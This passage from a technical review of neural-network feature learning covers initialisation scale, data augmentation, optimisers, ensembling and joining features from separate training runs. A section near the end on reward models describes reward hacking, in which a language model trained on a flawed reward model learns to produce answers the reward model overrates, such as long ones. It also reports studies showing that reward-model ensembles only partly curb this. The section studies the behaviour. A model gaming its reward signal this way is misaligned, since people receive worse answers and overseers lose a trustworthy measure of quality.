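and adds up the results. Training changes uᵢ and vᵢ, all of which start at the same value α. Every wᵢ is therefore zero at first, whatever α is, and there are no random differences between runs.

The gradient for uᵢ is proportional to uᵢ itself, so uᵢ grows exponentially while vᵢ shrinks. If the two-feature model has this form and training uses very small steps, the weights at any moment are

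w₁ = 2α² sinh(c), w₂ = 2α² sinh(1.1c)

where sinh(c) = (eᶜ − e⁻ᶜ)/2 and c increases from zero until w₁ + 1.1w₂ = 1. When α is large, a small c is enough, and sinh(c) is then almost equal to c. The weights end up in the ratio 1 to 1.1, as in the L2 solution. When α is small, c has to become large, and feature 2's slightly faster exponential growth gives it a large lead.

| Initial value α | w₁ | w₂ | Share of the output from feature 2 |
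|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 55% |
| 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 71% |
| 0.0001 | 0.15 | 0.77 | 85% |
| 0.0000000001 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 99% |
| Limit as α approaches zero | 0 | 0.91 | 100% |

Woodworth and colleagues proved that, in general, large initial values lead to the exact fit with the smallest L2 norm and small initial values to the one with the smallest L1 norm, although the loss contains no penalty. With large initial values, training changes each uᵢ and vᵢ only slightly relative to its size, and the model behaves like the very wide networks whose features stay fixed. With small initial values, the features compete, much as they do in multi-view theory.

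Feature 2's share of the output grows slowly as the initial values shrink, and reaches 99 per cent only when they are as small as 10⁻¹⁰. This may help explain why Shah and colleagues saw no change when they scaled the initial weights by factors from 0.1 to 10. In this model, feature 2 has the larger share for every α, and α only determines how much larger.

### Cutout and CutMix

Cutout and CutMix are data augmentation methods. Cutout blanks out a random rectangle in each training image. CutMix fills the rectangle with the same part of another training image and mixes the two labels in proportion to area. For example, if part of a cat image covers a quarter of a dog image, the new label is 75 per cent dog and 25 per cent cat.

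*Provable Benefit of Cutout and CutMix for Feature Learning* (Oh and Yun, 2024) compares Cutout and CutMix with ordinary training. Each example in its data consists of several patches, and only one contains a feature of the right class. One other patch contains strong noise, and the rest contain weak noise. Features are either common, rare or extremely rare. Unlike in multi-view data, no example contains two features of its class, so a network has to learn every feature to classify all the examples correctly.

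The network can learn the feature in an example or memorise the noise. Early in training, it learns a feature faster when more examples contain it, and it memorises noise faster when the noise is stronger. Oh and Yun choose the frequencies and strengths so that the order, from fastest to slowest, is common features, strong noise, rare features, weak noise and extremely rare features.

With ordinary training, the network learns the common features and then, as in multi-view theory, memorises the noise in the remaining examples instead of learning their features.

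Cutout sometimes removes the strong noise and leaves the feature, which happens in about 21 per cent of the altered copies if it blanks two of eight patches. The network can fit those copies quickly only by learning the rare feature. It still learns extremely rare features more slowly than the weak noise, which covers too many patches for Cutout to remove it all.

In CutMix, each patch counts equally towards the mixed label, so the loss is lowest when every patch of a training image contributes the same amount to the output. This forces the network to respond to every feature, however rare. The network also memorises all the noise, but this does little harm on new images.

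The theorems give the test error for each method. The last column applies them to the feature frequencies in Oh and Yun's simulation (80, 15 and 5 per cent).

| Training | Features learned | Test error in the theorem | Error for those frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Common | Half the share of rare and extremely rare examples | 10% |
| Cutout | Common and rare | Half the share of extremely rare examples | 2.5% |
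| CutMix | All | Almost zero | Almost zero |

The simulation had 300 examples of three patches each. It didn't meet all the conditions of the theorems, but the networks still learned the features the theorems predict. The proofs cover only a network with two trainable neurons, though simulations with ten neurons per class gave the same pattern.

The evidence is weaker on real images. Oh and Yun trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and reached 95.16 per cent accuracy with ordinary training (which included random crops and mirror images), 96.05 with Cutout and 96.29 with CutMix. To look for rare features, they trained on a tenth of the data and examined the images that each network got wrong, using a published score of how regular each image is for its class (harder images score lower). The mean score of these images was 0.687 with ordinary training, 0.679 with Cutout and 0.670 with CutMix.

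Oh and Yun take this as a sign that CutMix teaches the hardest features. But the differences are small, and any method that raises accuracy would probably have the same effect, because a better network gets more of the easier images right, so its remaining errors are mostly hard ones. Oh and Yun also show images that only the networks trained with augmentation classified correctly, such as frogs of unusual colours, but acknowledge that they couldn't measure the learned features directly.

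### Mixup

Mixup blends two whole images pixel by pixel and blends their labels in the same proportion, which is usually random. *Provably Learning Diverse Features in Multi-View Data with Midpoint Mixup* (Chidambaram, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studies a version that always uses equal parts.

In the simplest example, every image contains both features of its class, the first at strength β and the second at 1 − β, where β varies between 0.1 and 0.9. Suppose a network has learned only the first feature of each class, with a weight of 10. It correctly classifies an image of class A with β = 0.9 and an image of class B with β = 0.3. But for an equal blend of the two images, its outputs for A and B are 4.5 and 1.5, so it gives A a probability of 95 per cent, although the blend's label is half A and half B.

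If the network gives both features a weight of 10, each image contributes 10β + 10(1 − β) = 10, whatever the value of β. The blend then gives 5 for each class, and the probabilities match the label exactly. The network has to learn both features equally to reach the lowest possible loss on such blends.

This argument depends on how the strengths of the two features are related. If both were always at full strength, a network that had learned only one feature would also give equal outputs for the two halves of a blend, so Mixup would not push it to learn the other. Chidambaram and colleagues state that their result requires a dependency of this kind between the features.

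The argument extends to a two-layer network and data similar to Allen-Zhu and Li's. A feature counts as learned if the network still gives the right answer when the other feature of the class is set to zero. With ordinary training, the network learns exactly one feature for almost every class. With equal-parts Mixup, it learns both features for every class. The two networks are equally accurate on images that contain both features, and their accuracy differs only when one is missing.

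Their experiment on real images uses the same kind of test. They attached a second image to every training image, storing it in extra colour channels. For all the images in a class, the second image came from the same other class. They scaled the original by a random number γ and the attached image by 1 − γ. The extra channels were blank in the test images, so a ResNet-18 that had relied on the attached images would fail. The table gives the test errors in per cent, averaged over five runs.

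| Training | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.55 | 27.77 | 69.28 |
| Mixup, always equal parts | 14.84 | 22.29 | 53.61 |
| Mixup, random proportions | 9.66 | 18.52 | 53.42 |

(Fashion-MNIST is a collection of small pictures of clothing.)

Both kinds of Mixup reduced the errors, which suggests that the networks relied more on the original images. But Mixup usually improves accuracy on ordinary images too, and the table has no results for networks trained without the attached images, so some of the gain may be unrelated to the attached images. The two images were also scaled so that their strengths depended on each other in the way the theory requires.

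Random proportions worked at least as well as equal parts on all three datasets, even though the theorem covers only equal parts. The researchers prove that a linear model that has learned all features equally can't reach the lowest possible loss with any mix of proportions other than equal parts. Random proportions could still teach both features, and the researchers expect that they do.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation

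Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is designed to find flat minima. At each step, it moves the weights a short distance in the direction that increases the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights.

Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan argued in 2024 that SAM also balances how strongly a network learns different features. A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose there are two classes, and the output for the right class leads by 4 on an example the network has learned and by 0 on one it hasn't. Each example's gradient is 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives the right class. The gradients are therefore 0.018 and 0.5, so the unlearned example has about 28 times as much influence. If SAM's first step lowers both leads by 1, the gradients become 0.047 and 0.73, and the ratio falls to about 15.

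In multi-view data, most examples that the network has already learned also contain a feature that it hasn't. Increasing the influence of these examples gives the network more chance to learn that feature. The calculation assumes that the move lowers both leads equally, which won't be true in general. Flatness and better use of features could also occur together without one causing the other, as with Pham and colleagues' flatter minima in self-distillation.

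### Optimisers

An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time. Adam, a very common optimiser, also adjusts the step size separately for each weight.

Even without a penalty, different optimisers lead the two-feature model to different weights that all fit the data exactly. Starting from (0, 0), gradient descent moves along (1, 1.1) and ends at (0.45, 0.50). A simplified Adam that changes every weight by the same small amount moves along (1, 1) and ends at about (0.48, 0.48). An optimiser that always changes only the weight with the largest gradient ends at (0, 0.91).

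The difference is larger when one feature is weak. If feature 2 were a tenth the size of feature 1, it would account for 1 per cent of the output with gradient descent and 9 per cent with the simplified Adam. Equal steps therefore help a network use features with small values, though they could also amplify weak noise.

Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that researchers judge optimisers too much by their speed. They say this habit comes from convex problems, where, if there is only one minimum, every optimiser reaches it. A neural network's loss has many minima, and different optimisers can reach different ones, so researchers could design optimisers that lead to solutions with particular properties.

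In one example, Pascanu and colleagues compare SGD and AdamW (Adam with weight decay) with Shampoo, which accounts for how changing one weight affects the gradients of others. They argue that gradient descent overshoots because it treats each weight separately, and that this unnecessary movement spreads a network's activations over more directions than the task requires.

In one experiment, small networks with one hidden layer learned three versions of the MNIST digits one after another, each with its pixels in a different fixed order. Training with Shampoo best preserved performance on the earlier versions. In a network with 100 hidden neurons, the activations also had a lower effective rank with Shampoo than with SGD or AdamW, although all three runs started from the same weights.

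In a second test, a network learned the digits two classes at a time. It forgot the earlier pairs much more with Adam than with Shampoo, and lowering Adam's learning rate didn't help. The activations for different digits were also more alike with Adam.

These results show that the optimiser can change what a network computes internally. They don't show which features of the digits each network relied on. A lower rank of the activations, like a lower rank of the weights, could mean fewer features or a more compact combination of the same ones. Pascanu and colleagues describe their examples as closer to thought experiments than to a methodological contribution.

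Muon, a newer optimiser, may also change which features a network relies on. It makes the singular values of each update to a weight matrix roughly equal, which, by analogy with the simplified Adam, should strengthen directions with small gradients. To test this, researchers would have to train networks with SGD, Adam and Muon to the same accuracy and run swap tests on all of them.

### Tests on known features

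Few studies of regularisers include a swap test. The joined images of digits and photographs would suit one. Standard regularisers did not stop networks from relying on the digits in these images.

The theory gives some reasons for this. Dropout on the pixels leaves most zeros and ones recognisable, so the network can still classify the image without using the photograph. Weight decay favours small weights, and separating a zero from a one probably takes smaller weights than separating a car from a truck.

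CutMix may be more promising. If the pasted rectangle covers the digit but not the photograph, the two halves come from different images, and often from different classes. A network that uses only the digit can't tell whether the photograph is from the same class, so it can't predict the mixed label reliably, and using the photograph would lower its loss. But ordinary CutMix rectangles would rarely cover exactly one half, and the network might learn to use the photograph only for mixed images.

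## When averaging the outputs of several networks helps

Regularisers change which features a single network learns, whereas an ensemble averages the outputs of several networks without changing them. The ensemble can therefore use a feature that only some of its members have learned. How much this helps depends on how accurate the members are and how differently they err, and for squared error these two quantities determine the ensemble's error exactly.

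### Average error minus spread

Suppose M networks give the outputs f₁ to f_M for an input with target y, and the average of these outputs is f̄. Each member's error is its distance from the average plus the average's distance from the target:

fᵢ − y = (fᵢ − f̄) + (f̄ − y)

Squaring both sides and taking the mean over the members leaves no cross term, because the distances fᵢ − f̄ add up to zero. Therefore

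(f̄ − y)² = (1/M) Σ (fᵢ − y)² − (1/M) Σ (fᵢ − f̄)²

The error of the average equals the average error minus the spread of the members.

If two networks output 0.6 and 1.2 for a target of 1, their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. Each output is 0.3 from their mean of 0.9, so the spread is 0.3² = 0.09. The squared error of the averaged output is 0.10 − 0.09 = 0.01. If the second output were 0.8 instead of 1.2, its error would be the same size, but both outputs would be too low. The spread would fall to 0.01, and the squared error of the averaged output would rise to 0.09. This is still below the average error of 0.10, as it must be when the outputs differ, but above the better network's 0.04.

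Models A and B from the two-feature example give the same output on the training data, so averaging them changes nothing there. When feature 1 is missing, their outputs are −0.50 and 1.59. Their average squared error is 1.297, and subtracting the spread of their outputs, 1.092, gives the squared error of the averaged output, 0.205. Averaging networks that use different features helps only on inputs where those features disagree or one is absent.

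Adding members has a limit. If every member has an expected squared error of σ² and the errors of any two members have a correlation of ρ, the expected error of an average of n members is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With ρ = 0.5, ten members reduce the error to 0.55σ², and adding more members cannot bring it below 0.5σ². With ρ = 0.9, ten members only reduce it to 0.91σ². Networks that all learn the same easy feature, like those of Shah and colleagues, make the same errors, so their ρ is close to 1.

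### Why accuracy is different

The decomposition doesn't carry over simply to accuracy, because an answer is either right or wrong and small changes in the output often don't change the answer. Suppose three equally confident networks sort three images into two classes. If each network is wrong on a different image, each is 67 per cent accurate, and their average is right on all three. If each is right on only one image, and that image is different for each network, each is 33 per cent accurate, and their average is wrong on all three. Any two networks disagree on two of the three images in both cases, so the same amount of disagreement can raise or lower accuracy, depending on whether most of the networks are right on each image.

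Cross-entropy has a similar decomposition. If two networks assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 to the right label, their losses are 0.105 and 0.693, with a mean of 0.399. The averaged probability is 0.7, which has a loss of 0.357. The difference of 0.042 is called the Jensen gap, and it is never negative because the loss is convex in the probability. Unlike the spread in squared error, the gap depends on which label is right. A lower loss also doesn't guarantee more right answers.

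### Different training methods, different errors

In *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2022) examined how the errors of two image networks diverge as the networks are trained more differently. They collected 82 models and compared a standard ResNet-50 with the others on ImageNet. Most comparisons used only models with accuracies between 74 and 78 per cent, so that no model was much more accurate than the rest.

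They grouped the partners by how each differed from the ResNet-50: only in the random start, in settings such as weight decay and dropout, in architecture, in training objective, or in training data. For each pair, they measured the share of images that exactly one network got right. This share rose in that order and was largest when the partner differed in both objective and data.

A short calculation shows what such a pair can gain. If the two networks have a mean accuracy of a, and exactly one of them is right on a share c of the images, both are right on a share a − c/2. Suppose the averaged output gives the right answer on a share r of the images where they differ. The ensemble's accuracy is then about

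a + (r − ½) × c

Suppose exactly one of two networks is right on a share c of inputs, and averaging their outputs gives the right answer on a share r of those. Averaging then beats the networks' mean accuracy by c(r − 1/2), ignoring the occasional input where two wrong networks average to the right answer. The gain is 1.5 points when c is 10 per cent and r is 65 per cent, and about 6 points when c is 25 per cent and r is 75 per cent. If r is only a half, there is no gain, however often the networks differ.

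Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that r rises with c. When two networks differed only in the random start, the correct one was not noticeably more confident than the wrong one. When they differed in training data, the correct one was usually more confident, so averaging tended to give its answer. For example, CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, did better than the ResNet-50 on human-made objects but worse on nature. Networks of different architectures also specialised, but not in particular classes.

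The best result, 83.4 per cent, came from pairing the ResNet-50, which scored 76.5 per cent alone, with ALIGN, which scored 75.5 per cent. ALIGN, too, was trained on images and captions, not on ImageNet's labels. To get the most from such pairs, Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues first had to calibrate the models, rescaling their outputs so that confidence matched accuracy. Otherwise, an overconfident model could outweigh a better one.

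These comparisons don't fully separate the effects of objective and data. Only two models in the main comparison had a different objective but the same training data. ALIGN and CLIP were trained on images that the ResNet-50 was not, so part of the gain may come from additional information rather than from using the same examples differently.

### When a weaker member helps

Adding a less accurate model to an ensemble can improve it if the model's errors are different enough. For squared error, the condition is easy to derive. Suppose the better of two members has an expected error of σ₁², the weaker has σ₂², and the correlation between their errors is ρ. The expected error of their equal average is

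(σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂) / 4

An equal average of the two networks has a lower squared error than the better network's σ₁² if σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂ < 3σ₁². If their errors are uncorrelated, the weaker network's squared error can be up to 3 times the better one's. The limit falls to 1.7 times at ρ = 0.5 and 1.1 times at ρ = 0.9. An unequal average can help even above these limits, because a small enough weight on the weaker network reduces the error whenever ρ is less than σ₁/σ₂.

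Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found several pairs of this kind. The table gives ImageNet accuracies in per cent. "Zero-shot" means the model chose among the class names without training on ImageNet's labels.

| Stronger model | Weaker model | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 76.2 | CLIP-S, zero-shot, 63.3 | 77.7 |
| EfficientNet-B3, 80.9 | ALIGN, zero-shot, 75.5 | 84.9 |
| BiT-1k, 82.9 | ALIGN, zero-shot, 75.5 | 83.2 |
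| ALIGN, 84.7 | Inception-V3, 77.9 | 85.8 |
| CLIP-L, 85.1 | SEResNeXt-26d, 77.6 | 85.7 |

In the last four rows, the weaker model is the one, of those tried, that helped most. It always differed from the stronger model in its objective, its training data or both. CLIP-L gained from a network trained only on ImageNet's labels, while EfficientNet-B3, which was trained on those labels, gained from ALIGN. The researchers reached 86.7 per cent accuracy by adding several weaker models, none above 78 per cent, to BiT-1k. They picked each addition for its effect on the ensemble's accuracy, so that figure may be slightly inflated.

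### Pushing networks to disagree

If different errors are useful, rewarding networks for disagreeing during training might help. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* on 574 ensembles, mostly of four networks each. They trained the networks in each ensemble together, adding a loss term that could encourage or discourage disagreement between their output probabilities. They tried four such terms at various strengths.

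| Effect on test accuracy | Small networks (ResNet-8, LeNet) | Large networks (such as ResNet-18) |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement encouraged | Better in 73% of 86 ensembles | Worse in 61% of 134 ensembles; no significant change in 29% |
| Disagreement discouraged | Worse in 56% of 82 ensembles; unchanged in 40% | Similar or better in 74% of 149 ensembles |

The percentages depend on how strongly the researchers chose to encourage or discourage disagreement between networks, but small and large networks clearly responded differently. On the full ImageNet dataset, three ResNet-18 networks scored 71.49 per cent with ordinary training, 71.10 when moderately encouraged to disagree, 70.16 when strongly encouraged to, and 71.37 when mildly discouraged from it.

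When all members of an ensemble are right and confident, any disagreement makes the ensemble worse, because probabilities can't exceed 1. In the squared-error example, an output of 1.2 made up for one of 0.6, but no classifier can give the right label a probability of 1.2. Suppose four networks all give it 0.99, a loss of 0.01. If training pushes one of them down to 0.59, the others can't rise enough to compensate. The average falls to 0.89 and the loss rises to 0.12.

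Large networks classify most images correctly and confidently. The extra term would still help if it affected only the images they get wrong, but there is no way to know during training which test images those will be. Abe and colleagues found that an ordinary ensemble correctly classified most of the test images on which the extra term had produced the most disagreement. This was also true of small networks, but they make more wrong or uncertain predictions that disagreement can improve.

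Two further tests support this explanation. Large networks trained for regression, where outputs have no upper limit, did benefit when training encouraged them to disagree. The same encouragement harmed classifiers less when they were trained with label smoothing, which replaces a target probability of 1 with a slightly lower one to keep networks from becoming so confident.

Abe and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of test images made to resemble CIFAR-10. The two datasets differ only mildly, so this result doesn't show what would happen if an easy feature stopped predicting the label. Their experiments also rewarded networks for producing different outputs on the training data, which networks can do by becoming less certain rather than by learning different features. Methods designed to produce different internal features may give different results.

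### Stronger members or more varied ones

Even when variety doesn't reduce the members' accuracy, choosing better members may help an ensemble more. Abe and colleagues assembled more than a thousand ensembles of four separately trained networks, some with a single architecture and some with several. Among ensembles whose members were equally good on average, those with mixed architectures usually had a slightly lower loss. But the best ensembles consisted of the strongest networks, which made very similar predictions. The same was true on two out-of-distribution test sets.

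The decomposition makes the options easy to compare. Suppose one set of networks has an average loss of 0.50 and a Jensen gap of 0.12, so its ensemble loss is 0.38. A stronger and more uniform set with an average loss of 0.35 and a gap of 0.04 would have an ensemble loss of 0.31. The stronger set has the lower ensemble loss because its average loss is 0.15 lower, while its gap is only 0.08 smaller.

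This balance changes with the size of the members. In random forests, which average many decision trees, the best ensembles were the most varied. Abe and colleagues also widened simple classifiers with fixed random features, which always improved the ensemble. The improvement came from greater variety until a single classifier was wide enough to fit the training data perfectly. Beyond that width, variety fell and the improvement came from better individual classifiers. ResNets showed a similar turning point as their width or depth increased.

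These results are compatible with those of Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues, who mostly compared partners of similar accuracy, where variety is a clear advantage. Their largest gains came from models trained on other data, and Abe and colleagues list extra training data as one of the exceptions to their own conclusion. So if two candidates for an ensemble are about equally accurate, the one whose training differed more is the better choice. If one is much more accurate, the other has to make very different errors to be worth including, and a new random seed or a penalty on agreement rarely produces such errors in large classifiers.

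### Language models with limited text

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked in *Pre-training under infinite compute* how best to train a language model when computing power is unlimited but text is scarce. They trained models on 200 million tokens (words or parts of words) of web text and measured the cross-entropy per token on text the models had not seen.

The usual approach is to repeat the data and enlarge the model. Both eventually led to overfitting, and the loss didn't fall below about 3.75. The researchers then tuned the weight decay, learning rate and number of repetitions separately for each model size. The best weight decay for the largest models was 3.2, about 30 times the customary 0.1. With these settings, the loss fell steadily as the models grew. For N billion parameters (another name for weights), it followed

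0.05 / N^1.02 + 3.43

so even an infinitely large model should not get below 3.43.

The alternative was to train several models with different seeds and average their logits. Averaging three models of 300 million parameters each already gave better results than the predicted limit for a single model.

| Approach, on 200 million tokens | Loss |
|---|---|
| Usual settings, best single model | 3.75 |
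| Tuned settings, limit for ever larger single models | 3.43 |
| Limit for ever more 300-million-parameter members, settings tuned for one model | 3.34 |
| The same, with settings tuned for the ensemble | 3.27 |
| Limit for ever more and ever larger members | 3.17 |

The drop from 3.43 to 3.17 means that the ensemble gives the correct next token about 30 per cent more probability on average (as a geometric mean). The researchers estimate that the usual approach would need 5.17 times as much text to reach 3.17. Tuning a single model's settings accounts for a factor of 2.29, and ensembling roughly doubles that.

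The lowest limits rely heavily on extrapolation. Kim and colleagues got 3.17 by fitting a curve to the results for ensembles of up to five members at each of four model sizes, then fitting another curve to the four limits. Without extrapolation, their best ensemble, five models of 1.4 billion parameters, was worth 3.75 times as much text. The size of the members also mattered, since no number of models with 150 million parameters each would have beaten the limit for a single large model.

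An ensemble reached its lowest loss with settings that made its individual members worse. It needed about twice as many repetitions of the data and half as much weight decay as a single model, which made each member overfit more. A single 300-million-parameter model had a loss of 3.57 with its own best settings and 3.71 with the ensemble's, an increase of 0.14. The gain from averaging many members rose by more than this, from 0.23 to 0.44.

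This looks like the opposite of what Abe and colleagues found, which was that large ensembles got worse when their members were made more varied at the expense of quality. Their explanation can account for the difference. At a loss of 3.57, a model gives the correct next token a probability of under 3 per cent (again as a geometric mean). Few of its predictions are both right and confident, so there are fewer good predictions for disagreement among the members to make worse.

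Kim and colleagues use Allen-Zhu and Li's multi-view theory to explain why ensembling helps, suggesting that overfitted members may learn different views of the data. They didn't check which features the models used, and averaging would also remove errors due to overfitting even if all the members had the same features. Changing only the data order or only the initialisation between models gave most of the benefit of averaging, but changing the data order helped slightly more. This fits poorly with the theory, in which the initialisation selects the features.

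As with the ImageNet copies, the seed had little effect on a single model's performance. The standard deviation of the loss between runs was about 0.008, far less than the gain from averaging the models' outputs. Training ten models jointly, with one loss for their combined output, gave a loss only 0.02 lower than training one, which agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's results on images.

### One model in place of eight

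An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute to run as one of its members. To avoid this, Kim and colleagues distilled eight 300-million-parameter models into one model of the same size. They had the eight models generate text without a prompt, then trained the new model on one part real text to nine parts generated text.

The ensemble had a loss of 3.32 and the student 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best single model trained only on the real text. The student kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's gain, and its loss was below the predicted limit for an infinitely large single model. This agrees with the multi-view account of why distillation transfers features, though the student learned from generated text rather than soft labels. Training the student on text generated by the individual members worked better than training it on text generated by their average.

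Distilling just one model into another of the same size also helped, reducing the loss from 3.71 for the teacher to about 3.43 for the student. That reduction is more than half of the ensemble's gain over the best single model. The student needed real text to improve on its teacher. When it learned only from generated text, its loss was 4.07.

On three sets of multiple-choice questions, the best ensemble was also about 9 points more accurate on average than the best model trained with the usual settings. In another experiment, the researchers further trained copies of Llama 3.2, a 3-billion-parameter model that Meta had already trained, on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. One copy had an average score of 35.8 per cent on three mathematics tests. Averaging the outputs of two copies raised the score to 38.8 per cent, four to 40.4 and eight to 40.6. All the copies started from the same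 pretrained weights, so an ensemble can help even when its models share a starting point.

### Adapters on a shared backbone

In other cases, averaging the outputs of networks that share a starting point and differ only in their seeds adds almost nothing. Ying, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding*, trained models to predict activity in 1,000 regions of the brain while people watched episodes of *Friends* and several films. They froze the weights of a large pretrained model, the backbone, and inserted adapters, small trainable matrices whose output is added to that of the frozen layers. A trainable readout then turned the backbone's activations into predictions.

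Fifteen runs that differed only in the seed had almost the same score, a correlation of 0.326 with the measured activity, with a standard deviation of 0.0002. They also changed the predictions in similar ways (a correlation of 0.93), even though the adapters' changes to the weights were nearly at right angles (a mean cosine of 0.03). The runs' effects on the activations became more alike from layer to layer. The cosine between two runs' changes was 0.36 after the first layer, 0.60 after sixteen and 0.86 at the layer where the readout took its input.

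The weights were at right angles to each other because of how the adapters were designed. Each adapter is the product of two matrices, one of which starts with random values and changes little during training. That matrix largely determines the directions in which the adapter can change the weights, whatever the adapter learns.

Each run's predictions also had a part unique to that run, about a tenth the size of the whole prediction. This part's correlation with brain activity was −0.003, so it was noise. Removing noise of that size would raise the whole prediction's correlation only from about 0.326 to 0.328, however many seeds were averaged. Ying and colleagues found that ensembles of different seeds stopped improving at about twelve members.

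Changing the backbone or the type of readout made the models' errors much less alike. Training on different subsets of the data had little effect. Two models that shared 44 per cent of their training material had errors almost as strongly correlated as two that shared 99 per cent. An ensemble of 261 models with various backbones, readouts and settings scored 0.348 on the validation episodes, and a selection of 15 scored 0.347, compared with 0.331 for the best type of single model.

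The collection also shows why researchers have to measure accuracy and variety together. Ying and colleagues drew 2,000 random ensembles of 20 models. The members' average accuracy alone explained 23 per cent of the variation in the ensembles' scores, and the average correlation between their errors alone explained 5 per cent, but together they explained 97 per cent. Each explained little alone because the more unusual models were also less accurate, so the two effects partly cancelled.

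We can't tell from these studies exactly why using different seeds helped the mathematics models but not the adapters. Kim and colleagues trained all the weights of their model, while the adapters could change only a few directions. The tasks and the amounts of data were also very different.

### Reward models

Developers often use a reward model to train a language model on human preferences. The reward model is a second network, usually a pretrained language model fine-tuned on pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. It learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. The developers then train the original model to produce answers with high scores.

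A reward model may rely on a spurious feature. For example, if people usually preferred longer answers in the training pairs, it may give a high score to any long answer. A language model trained to maximize this score will tend to produce long answers whether or not they are good. This is called reward hacking. It makes errors in a reward model more harmful than errors in an ordinary classifier, because the language model learns to produce the answers that the reward model overrates.

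Averaging the scores of several reward models can reduce the errors in their scores if the models overrate different answers. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues compared ensembles of separately pretrained models with ensembles of models that shared one pretraining run and differed only in the fine-tuning seed. The reward models performed similarly on data like their training pairs, but often disagreed about the answers of a language model that had been trained to score highly. Both types of ensemble worked better than a single reward model, and the separately pretrained ensembles worked best. This fits D'Amour and colleagues' finding that BERT models from the same pretraining run relied on gender to a similar degree.

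Even the ensembles with separate pretraining didn't eliminate reward hacking, because in some cases all their members made the same kind of error. In the formula for n members, that shared error is the term ρσ², which averaging can't reduce. If every reward model has learned from the same preference data that longer answers are better, a language model can still raise the average score by writing longer answers.

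## Joining the features or weights of several runs in one network

In an ensemble that averages outputs, each feature keeps the importance it had in its own network after training. A new task may need a different balance. One way to get it is to remove the networks' final layers, combine their internal features into one list, and train a new classifier on that list. Averaging the networks' weights instead takes less computation and produces a single network of the original size.

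The two-feature model shows how joining features can help. Suppose that in a new task the two features vary independently and the target is feature 1 alone. The average of models A and B is often wrong because it gives the two features similar weight. A new linear classifier that receives the two outputs separately can multiply A's by 0.76 and B's by 0.24, which cancels feature 2 and leaves exactly feature 1. Rescaling A or B alone could not do this.

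### Joined networks against wider ones

In *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, Zhang and Bottou (2022) trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet ten times, changing only the random seed. They froze the networks, joined the activations of their last hidden layers, and trained a linear classifier on the joined activations for each of three other photograph collections, including iNaturalist, which has plants and animals sorted by species.

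They compared the joined networks with single networks whose layers were two or four times as wide. They also built networks from two or four ResNet-50s side by side and trained all the parts together with one loss. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

| Network | Weights (millions) | ImageNet | iNaturalist | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 23.5 | 75.58 | 37.91 | 73.23 | 90.57 |
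| Twice as wide | 93.9 | 77.58 | 37.34 | 72.65 | 90.86 |
| Four times as wide | 375 | 78.46 | 38.71 | 74.81 | 92.13 |
| Four trained together | 94 | 75.62 | 41.89 | 74.06 | 90.61 |
| Four trained separately, then joined | 94 | 78.15 | 46.55 | 78.19 | 93.09 |
| Ten trained separately, then joined | 235 | 78.36 | 49.65 | 79.61 | 93.75 |

On ImageNet, the widest network and the ten joined networks score almost the same. On iNaturalist, the joined networks score 11 points higher, with fewer weights. The size of the new classifier doesn't explain this gap, because four joined networks give it as many features as the network that is four times as wide, and they still score 8 points higher.

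Widening the network raised its ImageNet accuracy by almost 3 points but its iNaturalist accuracy by less than 1. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) may explain the difference. It found that in sufficiently wide networks, any two large enough groups of neurons in the last hidden layer were nearly copies of each other, apart from a little independent noise. Adding such neurons makes the existing features less noisy but doesn't add new features.

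Training four networks together mostly trained one of them. When Zhang and Bottou fitted a separate classifier to each of the four, the accuracies on ImageNet's training images were 74.3, 9.3, 1.0 and 0.4 per cent. This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's results for networks that share one loss. But the four together still scored 4 points more on iNaturalist than one ResNet-50, nearly half of the gain from joining four separate runs, so some of the benefit on that dataset didn't require separate training.

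Joining separate runs also helps with a deeper network. One ResNet-152 scored 39.7 per cent on iNaturalist, and ten joined together scored 52.7 per cent. These experiments show that separate runs contain different usable information, but nobody altered individual features to identify it.

### Why one run drops useful features

Zhang and Bottou explain the results by what a single run has a reason to keep. Let Φ be a list of features, and let C(Φ) be the lowest expected loss that any linear classifier can reach with them. Adding a second list can't raise this minimum, because the classifier can give the new features zero weight. So

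C(Φ₁ ∪ Φ₂) ≤ C(Φ₁)

If the two sides are equal, the second list adds nothing that a linear classifier can use on those data.

Suppose two training runs both reach the lowest loss that any features allow. Joining their features can't lower it further, so neither set adds anything useful to the other on data from the training source. On data from another source, the joined set may be much better than either alone. Real networks only approximate this ideal, which is why joining the features of ten ResNet-50s still added almost 3 points on ImageNet itself.

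A feature tends to survive training only if it lowers the loss when all the network's other features are present. A redundant feature receives little gradient, and weight decay shrinks its weights. To test the effect of weight decay, Zhang and Bottou trained ResNet-18 on one CIFAR dataset, then fitted a linear classifier to its features on the other.

| Training data | Weight decay | Accuracy on the training task's test set (%) | Accuracy on the other dataset (%) |
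|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No | 91.4 | 49.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 94.9 | 29.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | No | 70.4 | 78.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Yes | 76.8 | 75.9 |

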